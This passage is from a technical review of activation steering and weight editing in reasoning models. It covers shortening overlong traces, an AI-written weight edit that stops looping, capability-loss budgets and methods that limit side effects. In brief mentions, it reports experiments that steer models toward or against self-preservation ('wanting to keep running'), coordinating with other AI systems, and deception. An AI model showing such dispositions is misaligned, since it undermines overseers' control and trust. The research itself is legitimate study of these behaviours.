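h∥ = (h·û)û and h⊥ = h − h∥

Off-axis drift is the distance between the trained model's remainder and the original model's remainder on the same text, divided by the size of the full steering push, S = (α/100)‖h̄‖.

The second objective specified the whole activation. For each token t, the target was

h*(t) = h_base(t) + s(t) · S · û

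where h_base is the original model's activation and s is a schedule that reaches 1 at the forced-answer point and stays there. The loss had two terms:

L = L_LM + λ · mean of ‖h(t) − h*(t)‖² / S²

The first term, L_LM, is the usual next-token prediction loss on the trace. The second penalizes any departure from the target, averaged over all the thinking tokens and weighted by λ. Suppose h_base = (3, 4) and S = 1.25, so the target after the forced-answer point is (4.25, 4). A writer that produces (4.25, 5) has moved the right amount along û but still has a reconstruction error of 1²/1.25² = 0.64.

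With α = 25, this objective reduced thinking on the training problems by 25%, while accuracy fell from 81.2% to 79.2%. The push had to be sustained to shorten thinking much. At a lower strength, holding the push after the forced-answer point cut thinking by 11%, but raising it and then letting it fall again cut thinking by only 1%.

### Does off-axis drift explain the difference?

The measurements are consistent with drift causing the damage. In the eight runs that trained only the projection, activations moved between 5.2 and 6.3 times as far off the axis as along it. In the two reconstruction runs, they moved 2.1 and 3.7 times as far. Runs with more drift tended to have lower accuracy on the training problems (rank correlation −0.80, p = 0.008).

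Some of the same measurements suggest that drift is not the full explanation. The most successful run had the ratio of 3.7, so even its adapter changed the rest of the activation more than it changed the component along the stopping direction. Its median movement along û was only about 8% of the full push. The target keeps the other dimensions fixed, but the trained writer only approximates the target.

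Adapters that trained the MLP blocks as well as attention had lower accuracy than attention-only adapters at both strengths tested (69.8% and 74.0%). Jayabahu and Adeleke suggest that the extra capacity means the adapter could distort the off-axis dimensions more, but the reconstruction run that included the MLP blocks drifted less than the successful run, which trained only attention (0.27 against 0.30).

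The changes were also small in absolute terms. Drift in every run stayed within the original model's normal variation, and the median next-token KL divergence never exceeded 0.0015 nats. But the median barely reflects the few tokens that determine whether a model stops, so it could easily miss the changes that matter most.

Jayabahu and Adeleke ran a more direct test by keeping the projection objective and adding a penalty on drift, at three penalty weights. At the highest, drift fell from 0.77 to 0.04, but movement along û also fell, from 0.147 to 0.0008, so the penalty removed the intended change too. They call the result uninformative. They had fixed the pass threshold in advance and chose not to search for a smaller penalty weight afterwards. The experiments therefore show that reconstruction works better than projection here, but not how much of the advantage comes from reduced drift.

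### Results on new problems

The adapter trained on 24 problems then ran on five sets of problems it had not seen, with no steering code and a limit of about 16,000 tokens:

| Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Thinking saved | Traces finished before | Traces finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unseen problems with surplus thinking | 84.5% | 83.5% | 24% | 93% | 98% |
| AMC | 81.3% | 82.2% | 24% | 89% | 98% |
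| AIME 2024 | 51.2% | 49.2% | 24% | 69% | 94% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8% | 38.5% | 22% | 62% | 91% |
| MATH-500 | 93.4% | 93.0% | 20% | 97% | 99% |

Three training runs with different random seeds gave almost the same saving on AMC. The effect also depended on the direction. When Jayabahu and Adeleke repeated the training with a random direction of the same length, thinking on AMC increased by 3%. With a "value axis", a confidence direction built from a guessing game, it fell by 2%. The controls weren't matched to the halt vector on KL divergence, so they may have disturbed the model more or less than it did. Still, the value axis had little effect even though it is a meaningful direction that could have worked.

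Across the 100 unseen problems, the adapter tended to cut a larger share of the trace when more of the original came after the forced-answer point, with a correlation of 0.70 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.85). At a strength of 10, thinking fell by 11% on training problems with surplus thinking and barely changed on problems without it.

Much of the saving on hard problems may come from traces that used to reach the limit. With the adapter, the model finishes its thinking in another quarter of its traces on AIME 2024, but its accuracy did not rise. Most of these newly finished traces must have ended in wrong answers, unless the adapter lost about as many correct answers elsewhere as it gained from them. Traces that used to reach the limit can't explain the whole saving on MATH-500, where the model already finished 97% of its traces without the adapter.

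Average accuracy over the five sets was flat, so the adapter recovered none of the 16 points that perfect stopping would add. It removes surplus thinking, and perhaps some reversals of correct answers, but any answers it saves are offset by others it loses. Jayabahu and Adeleke use "held accuracy" to mean a change within about 2 points, and they put the sampling error at about 4 points.

They do not claim a better trade-off between length and accuracy than other methods for shortening traces. DEER, one such method, ends the thinking when the model's confidence passes a threshold. In their implementation of DEER, it shortened traces by 64% on the unseen problems and raised accuracy by 5 points, but on AIME 2024 it shortened them by 26% and lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. That loss is two of 30 problems at one attempt each, so it is weak evidence that the adapter is safer for accuracy. The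 adapter's clearer advantage is that it needs no monitoring during generation.

More training also weakened the effect. After 12 passes over 150 problems, the adapter saved only 0.2% on the unseen set. The two loss terms conflict because L_LM rewards the model for reproducing whole traces, including the part after the forced-answer point. Jayabahu and Adeleke kept the saving between 22 and 25% by training up to six adapters on 24 problems each and averaging their weights.

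They also acknowledge that they tested a single model, that scores depend on the program that grades the answers, and that they have yet to try anything outside mathematics. The lack of tests outside mathematics matters most for judging side effects. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) found that steering with weight-space directions for traits such as sycophancy often generalizes further than activation steering. If the same is true of stopping, the adapter could shorten a model's work on code or legal analysis, where nobody has located a forced-answer point.

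### Removing a direction from selected weights

Some steering can go into the weights without any training. If a matrix W writes into the residual stream, replacing it with

W′ = W − uuᵀW

removes everything it would have written along u. *ThinkEdit* (2025) applied this idea to models distilled from R1 that sometimes reason too briefly. The researchers found a direction for short reasoning and a small set of attention heads that contribute strongly to it, then removed the direction from those heads' output matrices.

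*ThinkEdit* reports editing 0.1% of the model's parameters, while Syed's later *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) puts the figure at 0.2%, in about 4% of the heads. The edit raised accuracy by 5.44% where reasoning had been too short and by 2.43% overall. The halt vector shortens traces in the same family of models, so these models evidently reason too little in some cases and too much in others.

### How GPT-6 Astra stopped a model from looping

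A larger version of the same operation drew wide attention in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient training. In thinking mode, the model looped so often that 93% of its answers to MATH-500 hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, which raised accuracy from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that hit the limit to 33%.

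Astra did not find this edit from the raw weights alone, although the post's subtitle says "natively reading and writing". It could also write Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of text, as Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*. Astra used these tools to compute the looping direction, u, from just four pairs of short synthetic texts.

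Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works. An MLP block ends with a matrix whose columns are w₁, w₂, and so on. If the activations inside the block are a₁, a₂, and so on, the block adds

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

to the residual stream. Astra replaced selected columns with

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − β(u·wⱼ)u

If u = (1, 0) and wⱼ = (2, 3), setting β = 1 removes the component along u and gives (0, 3). Astra's final choice of β = 6 gives (−10, 3). This reverses the component and makes it five times as large, so a column that pushed the model towards looping now pushes it away.

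Barry's summary of Astra's logs shows how Astra made this choice. On practice problems, the original model scored about 9%. Removing the direction from every column in layers 15 and 19 raised this to 33%, and β = 3 raised it to 48%. A random direction gave only 12.5%. The model scored 55% with β = 6 applied to only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most along u in looping text.

### The edit as activation steering

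Adding up the changes to all the selected columns shows what the edit does at each token. It adds

−β · (a₁(u·w₁) + a₂(u·w₂) + …) · u

to the residual stream. The direction is always u, and the strength is a weighted sum of the current activations. Wang and colleagues conclude that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering that depends on context. It has the same form as the steering that Cai and colleagues learned for late layers, h + g(h)·u, except that g is linear here and Astra chose it by trial and error. When Wang and colleagues trained the weights in this sum, which they call a "sensing vector", the edit worked better still.

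Because the strength is linear, the push never switches off completely outside loops. Syed found that the selected columns write 40 to 56% more along u on looping traces than on finished ones, so on text without loops the edit still pushes about two thirds as hard as it does on looping text.

Turning off the thinking mode directly tests whether this matters, since the model then rarely loops and has little to gain from the edit. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen* (2026) reports a replication by Jonathan Coletti in which the edit lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.2 points (95% interval: −4.3 to −0.1). Scores also fell by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Syed also found a drop on MATH-500, from 41.0% to 37.2%, but gains of about 2 points on GSM8K and on the programming problems of HumanEval. Accuracy on MATH-500 thus fell slightly in both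 replications, but the effect on other tasks remains unclear.

Little of the sixfold rise in the same setting was new ability, since the edit brought thinking mode up to a level the original model could already reach with thinking off. Novaknown cites a rerun in which the original model scored between 44.0 and 51.7% without thinking, at the same token limit. On IFEval, accuracy in thinking mode rose from 21% to 62%, but the model looped there too. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, gained at most 0.9 points from Astra's edits on MATH-500.

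Barry built the aim of leaving other text alone into the search itself. He labelled tokens from the model's own traces as looping or productive, then looked for the smallest set of column weights v that satisfied

v·a ≤ −δ on looping tokens, and |v·a| ≤ ε on productive ones

so that the edit pushes looping tokens away from u by at least δ and moves productive tokens by at most ε. No v met every condition, so the program penalized violations instead of forbidding them. Using Astra's direction and only eight columns per layer, this edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's. With a direction averaged from the model's own traces, it scored 47.8%, a smaller disadvantage than Wang and colleagues' description of synthetic texts as "substantially more effective" might suggest. Barry ran these tests in thinking mode, so they don't show whether the smaller edit also does less harm when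 there are no loops to stop.

### A constant push for comparison

Syed's own edits differ from Astra's. He trained only the weights with the largest gradients, using the model's correct answers to mathematics problems, and changing as few as 140 weights stopped most of the looping. Most of those weights multiply activations that barely vary. If such an activation has mean μ and training changes its column by Δ, the edit adds roughly μΔ at every token. An edit confined to these columns is therefore roughly a constant steering vector stored in the weights. When Syed replaced such an edit with three fixed vectors in the first three layers, the model scored 45.8% on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% with the edit and 11.5% with neither.

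The next table compares the edits on MATH-500 at Astra's token limit. An answer counts as correct only if the model finished thinking.

| Edit | Accuracy | Traces finished | Accuracy when finished | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 21,966 |
| Syed's, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 87.6% | 52.2% | 6,861 |
| Astra's plus Syed's larger edit at half strength | 62.2% | 91.8% | 67.8% | 11,523 |

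The mostly constant push gets more traces to finish, but nearly half of the finished answers are wrong. Astra's push lets the model think for much longer, so it answers more accurately but often runs out of tokens. At half strength, the two together did better than either alone, although Syed chose that strength using the test problems. At full strength, the combination scored 49.7%, below Astra's push alone, which supports Hewitt's warning that the effect of adding two vectors has to be tested.

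The two kinds of edit also had opposite effects when applied to programming. With thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model finished 61 of its 164 traces on HumanEval. Astra's edit raised this to 105, while Syed's larger edit, trained only on mathematics, lowered it to 36.

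## How much held-out capability does a change in behaviour cost?

Held-out capability is performance on tasks that nobody used to build or tune the intervention. Syed trained his edit on mathematics, where it helped, but it made programming performance worse. Such losses are the usual difficulty in measuring steering's side effects, because researchers can only limit losses on tests that somebody runs. In the most careful study so far, steering usually stayed within a 3-point limit on losses in three chosen tests, but accuracy on school mathematics, which the limit did not cover, fell by about 10 points.

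### A budget for capability loss

Raj first set a limit on the loss of held-out capability, then looked for the largest change in behaviour within that limit. Repeating this for several limits gives the behaviour-capability frontier, which is the largest change in behaviour available at each limit.

The experiment covered four instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, wanting to keep running, preferring immediate rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems. For each behaviour, Raj built difference-of-means vectors from pairs of opposed answers to the same question. The behaviour score is the probability the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour, out of the two answers in the pair.

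Raj chose the layer based only on its effect on behaviour. After quickly scanning every layer to find the most promising region, Raj tested nine layers at nine strengths, from −2 to 2, and picked the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.

Only then did capability come in. The budget, ε, applied to three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage). For each strength α and benchmark k, let Lₖ(α) be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A strength is feasible if

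min over k of Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

On each of the three benchmarks, the loss must stay within the budget even at the pessimistic end of its interval. Suppose that at α = 1 accuracy changes by −0.4, −0.9 and +0.2 points, with lower ends of −1.3, −2.2 and −0.8. The lowest of these is −2.2, so this strength is feasible with a budget of 3 points but not with a budget of 1 point, even though no measured loss reaches 1 point.

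Raj chose the feasible strength with the largest behavioural effect, or zero if no other strength was feasible. Raj then fixed the layer and strength and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if its behavioural effect was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks met the rule again. If a setting failed, Raj did not try another strength, since that would have turned the test into more tuning.

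Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more or less of the behaviour) give 56 settings for each budget:

| Budget | Settings with nonzero strength | Survived on new questions | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The behavioural effects carried over to the new questions almost unchanged. Across all the frozen settings, the behaviour score changed by an average of 0.125 on the tuning questions and 0.124 on the new ones. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect, but only 9 met the capability rule.

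Some of those failures are probably statistical. Suppose steering changes 60 of 1,500 answers, half of them for the better. Accuracy stays the same, but the standard error is √60 / 1,500, or about 0.5 points, so the lower end of the interval is about −1. A strength that changes more than about 4% of the answers will therefore usually fail a 1-point budget even if it does no net harm. Raj acknowledges that the strictest budget is sensitive to sample size. A strength that barely passed on the tuning questions can also easily fail on new ones.

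Four of Mistral's five nonzero settings stayed within the 1-point budget, but none of Llama 2's three did. Raj fixed the layer before looking at capability, so the frontier shows only the best strength at that layer. Another layer might give nearly the same behaviour with less loss of capability.

### Losses that the budget did not cover

Raj then ran the settings from the 3-point budget on two tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose by an average of 6.6%, or about 0.06 nats per token.

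The GSM8K test used only 64 questions, so each is worth 1.6 points, and the loss in accuracy was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings. The average across settings is more reliable than any single result, but less reliable than an average of 56 independent tests, because every setting used the same questions. Stronger steering, measured relative to the usual activation length, tended to reduce performance more on both tests, with rank correlations of 0.57 on GSM8K and 0.82 on WikiText-2.

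Scores on the protected tests may have held up better than scores on GSM8K because the protected tests are multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers.

Steering also left some free-form answers unfinished. Raj gave each model 24 prompts for each of three behaviours and let it write up to 4,096 tokens. Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of its 24 answers when steered against refusal and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination, but it finished every answer without steering. Neither vector targeted length or repetition, so a vector meant to prevent one kind of wrong turn could plausibly cause another.

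The intended effects were also less dependable in free text. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 4. Steering moved the sycophancy score as intended, from 2.29 down to 1.35 or up to 2.77. But the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered to raise it or lower it.

### Steering against a plain instruction

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 methods for a wider set of side effects, using a test suite called SteerScope. SteerScope builds on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues that compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 target concepts. AxBench's only measures of side effects were fluency and whether the answer still addressed the instruction.

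SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures the intended effect, by asking a judge model how clearly an answer expresses the target concept on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, including fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The other three measure how well the effect transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples. For the side effects, Yang and colleagues combine the eleven metrics into one number,

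D = (1/11) Σ (xⱼ(0) − xⱼ(α)) / sⱼ

where xⱼ(0) and xⱼ(α) are the scores on metric j without and with steering, and sⱼ is the width of the metric's scale. They reverse the sign for metrics where a lower score is better. A value of 0.1 means an average loss of a tenth of the scale. The average can hide a concentrated loss: if fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 out of 2 and nothing else changes, D is only 0.018.

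Of the 23 methods, 19 steer activations. The other four are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting. All 23 ran on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. In the main prompting baseline, another language model writes a short instruction to include the concept, and this goes before the user's question.

No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than this baseline without also causing more side effects. A-PSR, a trained method that acts at every layer and sets its strength token by token, led on AxBench's measures. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, but with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12. To check whether the conclusion depends on weighting the eleven metrics equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no competing setting had both a stronger effect and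 a smaller loss than the baseline. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, this held in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

The comparison favours prompting in one respect, since "mention this concept" is easy to put into words. A reasoning habit might be harder to request. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested this by trying to shorten the working that three models write on MATH-500. They built the vectors from pairs of long and short solutions to the same problems, all with correct answers. The table compares a prompt with whichever activation method shortened the working most:

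| Model | Prompt: length | Prompt: accuracy | Steering: length | Steering: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −41.5% | −3.6 points | −3.2% | +1.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −29.6% | −3.4 points | −22.8% | −16.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | −38.4% | −4.6 points | −2.3% | 0.0 points |

Steering did little harm in Qwen and Gemma because it had very little effect on them. In Llama, it shortened the working, but by less than the prompt did, and it lowered accuracy by about five times as much.

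Steering did much worse in these results than it did with models that write long traces. On the same benchmark, SEAL and Vitenko's averaged vector both shortened traces considerably without losing much accuracy. A likely reason is that long traces contain more text the model can leave out. Without steering, Qwen3-8B solved only 10% of the AIME 2024 problems in *RealControlBench*, which suggests that it was not writing long traces there, whereas in thinking mode it solved over half of Liu and Honavar's contest problems.

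### Stronger steering

In SteerScope, effect and damage generally rose together as steering strength increased. The damage may grow faster than the effect, because the KL divergence caused by a small push rises with the square of its strength. Doubling the strength would quadruple the KL divergence on unrelated text, but might only roughly double the intended change in token scores.

Weak steering sometimes improved performance on unrelated tests. At low strengths, some methods slightly raised the smaller Gemma model's MMLU accuracy. When Yang and colleagues reversed the directions, the gains disappeared or became losses, so they came from the particular directions and not from just any small disturbance.

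At high steering strengths, the intended effect declines too. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets at layer 15, with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. The trait score rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, almost to zero at the highest strengths.

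The result also depended on the type of target. These are the average trait scores, next to those from a prompt that tells the same model to play the role:

| Type of target | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social roles, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

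Formatting targets varied widely. Steering produced double spacing reliably but often did worse than a prompt at writing in capitals.

Across all targets, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, while prompted answers averaged about 88 for coherence and 79 to 82 for relevance. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice. Bas and Novak don't break the scores down by type of target, but they describe public figures as the worst case, with quality falling early as the strength rises.

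Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the biography of Marie Curie. This would fit the evidence on reasoning, where making a model hesitate less has proved easier than giving it the right premise. Their sweep over steering strengths partly conflicts with this conclusion. Social roles and formatting peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined sooner. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both analyses.

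### Unfamiliar prompts

A steering strength that looks acceptable on familiar prompts may do more harm on others. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and chose the strength that worked best on English prompts. They then gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how two scores, each from 0 to 2, changed relative to the unsteered model in the same language. "Relevance lost" is the fall in how well answers address the instruction.

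| Model and method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 2 billion weights, difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion weights, A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 9 billion weights, prompt | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
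| 9 billion weights, difference of means | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 9 billion weights, A-PSR | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The concept appeared about as clearly in the other languages as in English, but the answers lost more relevance. For difference of means in the smaller model, the losses of relevance and fluency both more than doubled. Checking only the intended effect on new prompts would have missed this. Part of the extra loss may come from tuning the steering strength on English.

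Changing the topic can also weaken the intended effect. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. In the nine cases where a vector had clearly worked on its own topic, the median effect on the other topic was less than half as large.

### From short answers to long traces

These studies provide weaker evidence about reasoning models than their breadth suggests, because they used instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion weights and mostly short answers. SteerScope's judge was given at most 128 tokens, and its mathematics problems came from the easiest of MATH's five levels. Larger size alone probably doesn't remove the side effects, since *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, a 2026 conference paper, found that changing one behaviour altered others in models with up to 70 billion weights.

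A capability loss from steering that is too small to detect in short answers could be serious in a long reasoning trace. Suppose that steering causes a damaging error at one token in 10,000, and that errors are independent. An answer of 128 tokens then has a 1.3% chance of containing at least one error, while a trace of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance.

This calculation assumes that the model never recovers, but von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models usually do recover from planted errors. *TrustMI* (2026) provides some evidence that a reasoning trace can limit the damage from steering. The study steered how much a model trusts its user and measured performance on harmless tool-use tasks. With thinking off, the strongest steering in one direction lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 68.6% to 54.0%. With thinking on, the score fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%. But the trace was not steered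 in this test, so the model could work out what to do undisturbed. The thinking runs also had four times the token limit.

Steering a reasoning trace to prevent wrong turns may also interfere with the model's ability to recover from them. Cheng and colleagues studied cases where a model proposed a wrong answer but had shown, in the same trace or another, that it could find the right one. Steering the model to be more confident just after the wrong answer made it slightly less likely to recover. The same steering preserved right answers at least as well as no steering, so average accuracy barely changed even though the model had become worse at correcting itself.

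In Nwadike and colleagues' experiments on number puzzles, steering before every calculation mostly did harm. Also steering after every result and every return to an earlier state caused the largest increases in spoiled outcomes. None of their directions helped to begin with, so this shows how damage can accumulate, but not how quickly it would with a useful method.

### Reasoning tests outside the vector's domain

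The most direct evidence comes from testing a vector built on one kind of reasoning problem on another kind, without retuning. Some of these tests stay within mathematics. Sun and colleagues applied vectors that lengthen the reasoning on GSM8K to the harder MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 36.4% to 38.2%, a gain of nine problems out of 500. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) tests vectors from GSM8K on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, in three reasoning models.

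Even within mathematics, a gain on one test does not reliably predict a gain on another. Cai, Hu and colleagues built vectors from 160 MATH-500 problems, tuned them on 60 and tested them on the remaining 280. They then tested the same vectors and settings on two contests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. On Qwen3-8B, all five activation methods gained between 1.4 and 2.9 points on MATH-500, but none improved on AMC. Four of the five improved on AIME, where the best method went from 3 to 8 problems out of 30. On Llama, the same method raised the AMC score from 10 to 14 problems out of 40 but lowered the AIME score from 2 problems to 1.

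Most of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The vectors also have a built-in weakness. The positive examples were GPT-5.1's solutions and the negative ones were the model's own, so the difference between them includes GPT-5.1's writing style as well as anything that makes its solutions correct.

Programming is a better test of whether a mathematics vector does harm elsewhere. The gains of SEAL's vector on LiveCodeBench have a more recent parallel in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026). That study combined a steering vector with reinforcement learning on mathematics in four small Qwen and Llama models. Applying the vector to LiveCodeBench raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts:

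| Model | Vector off | Vector on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 30.5% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.4% | 20.9% |

All four models improved, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for one model. But the models had been trained with the vector, so the comparison doesn't show what the vector would do in a model trained without it. More varied attempts can also raise the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, without making any single attempt more reliable.

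Some evidence also supports transfer in the opposite direction, from general reasoning to mathematics. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors for different types of logical reasoning, such as deduction, each improved accuracy on GSM8K.

Syed's mathematics edit, by contrast, harmed performance in programming. It applies a roughly constant push, while SEAL applies one only at line breaks. This may be why only SEAL's gains carried over, though the models and token limits also differed.

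The domain a steering vector is applied to may matter more than the domain it came from. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to acknowledge in their written reasoning that the prompt contained a hint. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, where it worked with vectors from any of the datasets. Neither good results on the domain a vector came from nor the cosine similarities between vectors would have predicted this pattern. The similarities were moderate even where steering had no effect.

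A vector can also work as intended across domains while its effect on other capabilities remains unknown. *Chain of Risk* (2026) steered reasoning models away from unsafe content, which reduced such content in both traces and final answers, including on prompts from sources not used to build the vectors. This result measures the target behaviour, which can transfer well while answer quality gets worse, as SteerScope's results in other languages show.

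## How can the drift be limited?

Researchers have tried to limit non-target drift in four ways: choosing a less disruptive change with the same effect on the target, capping the steering strength, steering only when the model seems likely to fail, and training the model to keep particular behaviours.

### A cheaper route to the same alignment

Two changes of equal size to a model's activations can disturb the model to very different degrees. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces COAST, a method based on this fact. A researcher sets how closely the steered activation must align with the target direction, and COAST searches for the activation that meets this requirement while changing other features as little as possible.

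Let h be the original activation, x the steered one and d the target direction, all scaled to length 1. The requirements are

‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = α

where α is the desired cosine between x and d. If f is the direction of some other feature, steering changes the activation's component along f by f·(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all other features gives the expected damage:

mean of (f·(x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), with Σ = mean of ffᵀ

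Nobody has a list of all the features in a model, so Nguyen and colleagues compute Σ from recorded activations instead. Their method then penalizes a move most along directions in which activations are usually large.

Suppose that Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the model uses the first coordinate more heavily than the second. A move of (1, 0) has a penalty of 9, while a move of the same length along the second coordinate, (0, 1), has a penalty of only 1. Suppose also that the target behaviour depends equally on both coordinates, and that steering has to raise their sum by 1. Moving by (0.5, 0.5) gives a penalty of 9 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. The smallest possible penalty is 9 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.9, from moving by (0.1, 0.9). This example leaves out the fixed length because, in two dimensions, only two points would meet both requirements. With thousands of dimensions, many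 points do.

If changes in every direction are penalized equally, the best x is a plain rotation of h towards d. COAST starts from this rotation and takes small steps that lower the penalty while keeping the length and the alignment fixed. It then restores the activation's original length. The extra computation slowed generation by 0.9 to 4%.

The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The steering changed whether the models refused certain requests, and six short tests of 100 questions each measured capability. At equal steering success, COAST kept up to 20 points more accuracy than adding a vector. The comparison with plain rotation is much closer. These are accuracies averaged over a range of steering strengths:

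| Model | Six tests, rotation | Six tests, COAST | GSM8K, rotation | GSM8K, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 60.4% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 65.7% | 67.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9% | 72.2% | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4% | 71.4% | 61.7% | 62.0% |

Average steering success also differed by at most about 2 points. Most of COAST's advantage over addition therefore seems to come from rotating the activation at a fixed length, and little from Σ. GSM8K, the test closest to a reasoning trace, may be an exception. COAST did slightly better there in all four models, but with 100 questions the gains are too small to be sure of.

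Nguyen and colleagues also found that the Qwen model's accuracy fell as the damage score rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six tests. But stronger steering raises the damage score and lowers accuracy, so the plain distance between x and h would probably correlate with accuracy too. A better test would compare methods that move the activation equally far but have different damage scores.

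COAST protects directions according to how large activations usually are along them, which may differ from how much the output depends on them. For example, if a direction is active only when the model detects a mistake, activations along it would be small on average over ordinary text, so COAST would protect it only weakly. Computing Σ from traces in which the model corrects errors would protect it more, though only to the extent that activations along it are large in those traces.

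COAST also takes the target direction d as given. If d itself carries something the model needs, as Liu's overthinking direction seems to, every activation that meets the alignment requirement will disturb what the model needs. The damage formula assumes that features are directions, which Hewitt's objection calls into question.

### Restoring the length after removal

*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method, CREST, that also keeps the length fixed. CREST works on the outputs of individual attention heads in models that write long traces.

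CREST first labels each step of a trace as "non-linear" if it contains a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and trains a probe on every head to recognise these steps. For each head with one of the most accurate probes, it averages the head's output over the non-linear steps and keeps only the part of this average that lies along the main directions of variation in that layer. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a vector v. At the end of each step, CREST removes the component of the head's output along v, then restores the output's original length. This is the rotation to 90° described earlier, which turns (3, 4) into (0, 5) when v = (1, 0).

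This leaves no steering strength to set too high, but someone still has to choose the number of heads. Zhang, Wu and colleagues chose about 38% of them after tests on AIME problems.

Keeping the length fixed can still change other parts of the vector. In the example, the second coordinate rises from 4 to 5, even though it is orthogonal to v. The increase is 25% because the vector had a cosine of 0.6 with v. With a cosine of 0.1, it would be 0.5%.

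CREST also averages a head's output over non-linear steps without subtracting the average over ordinary steps. The resulting vector can therefore include output that the head produces in every kind of step, which CREST would also remove.

Even so, the results outside mathematics are good. Zhang, Wu and colleagues built the vectors from MATH-500 problems and applied them without retuning to programming, science questions and calendar planning:

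| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
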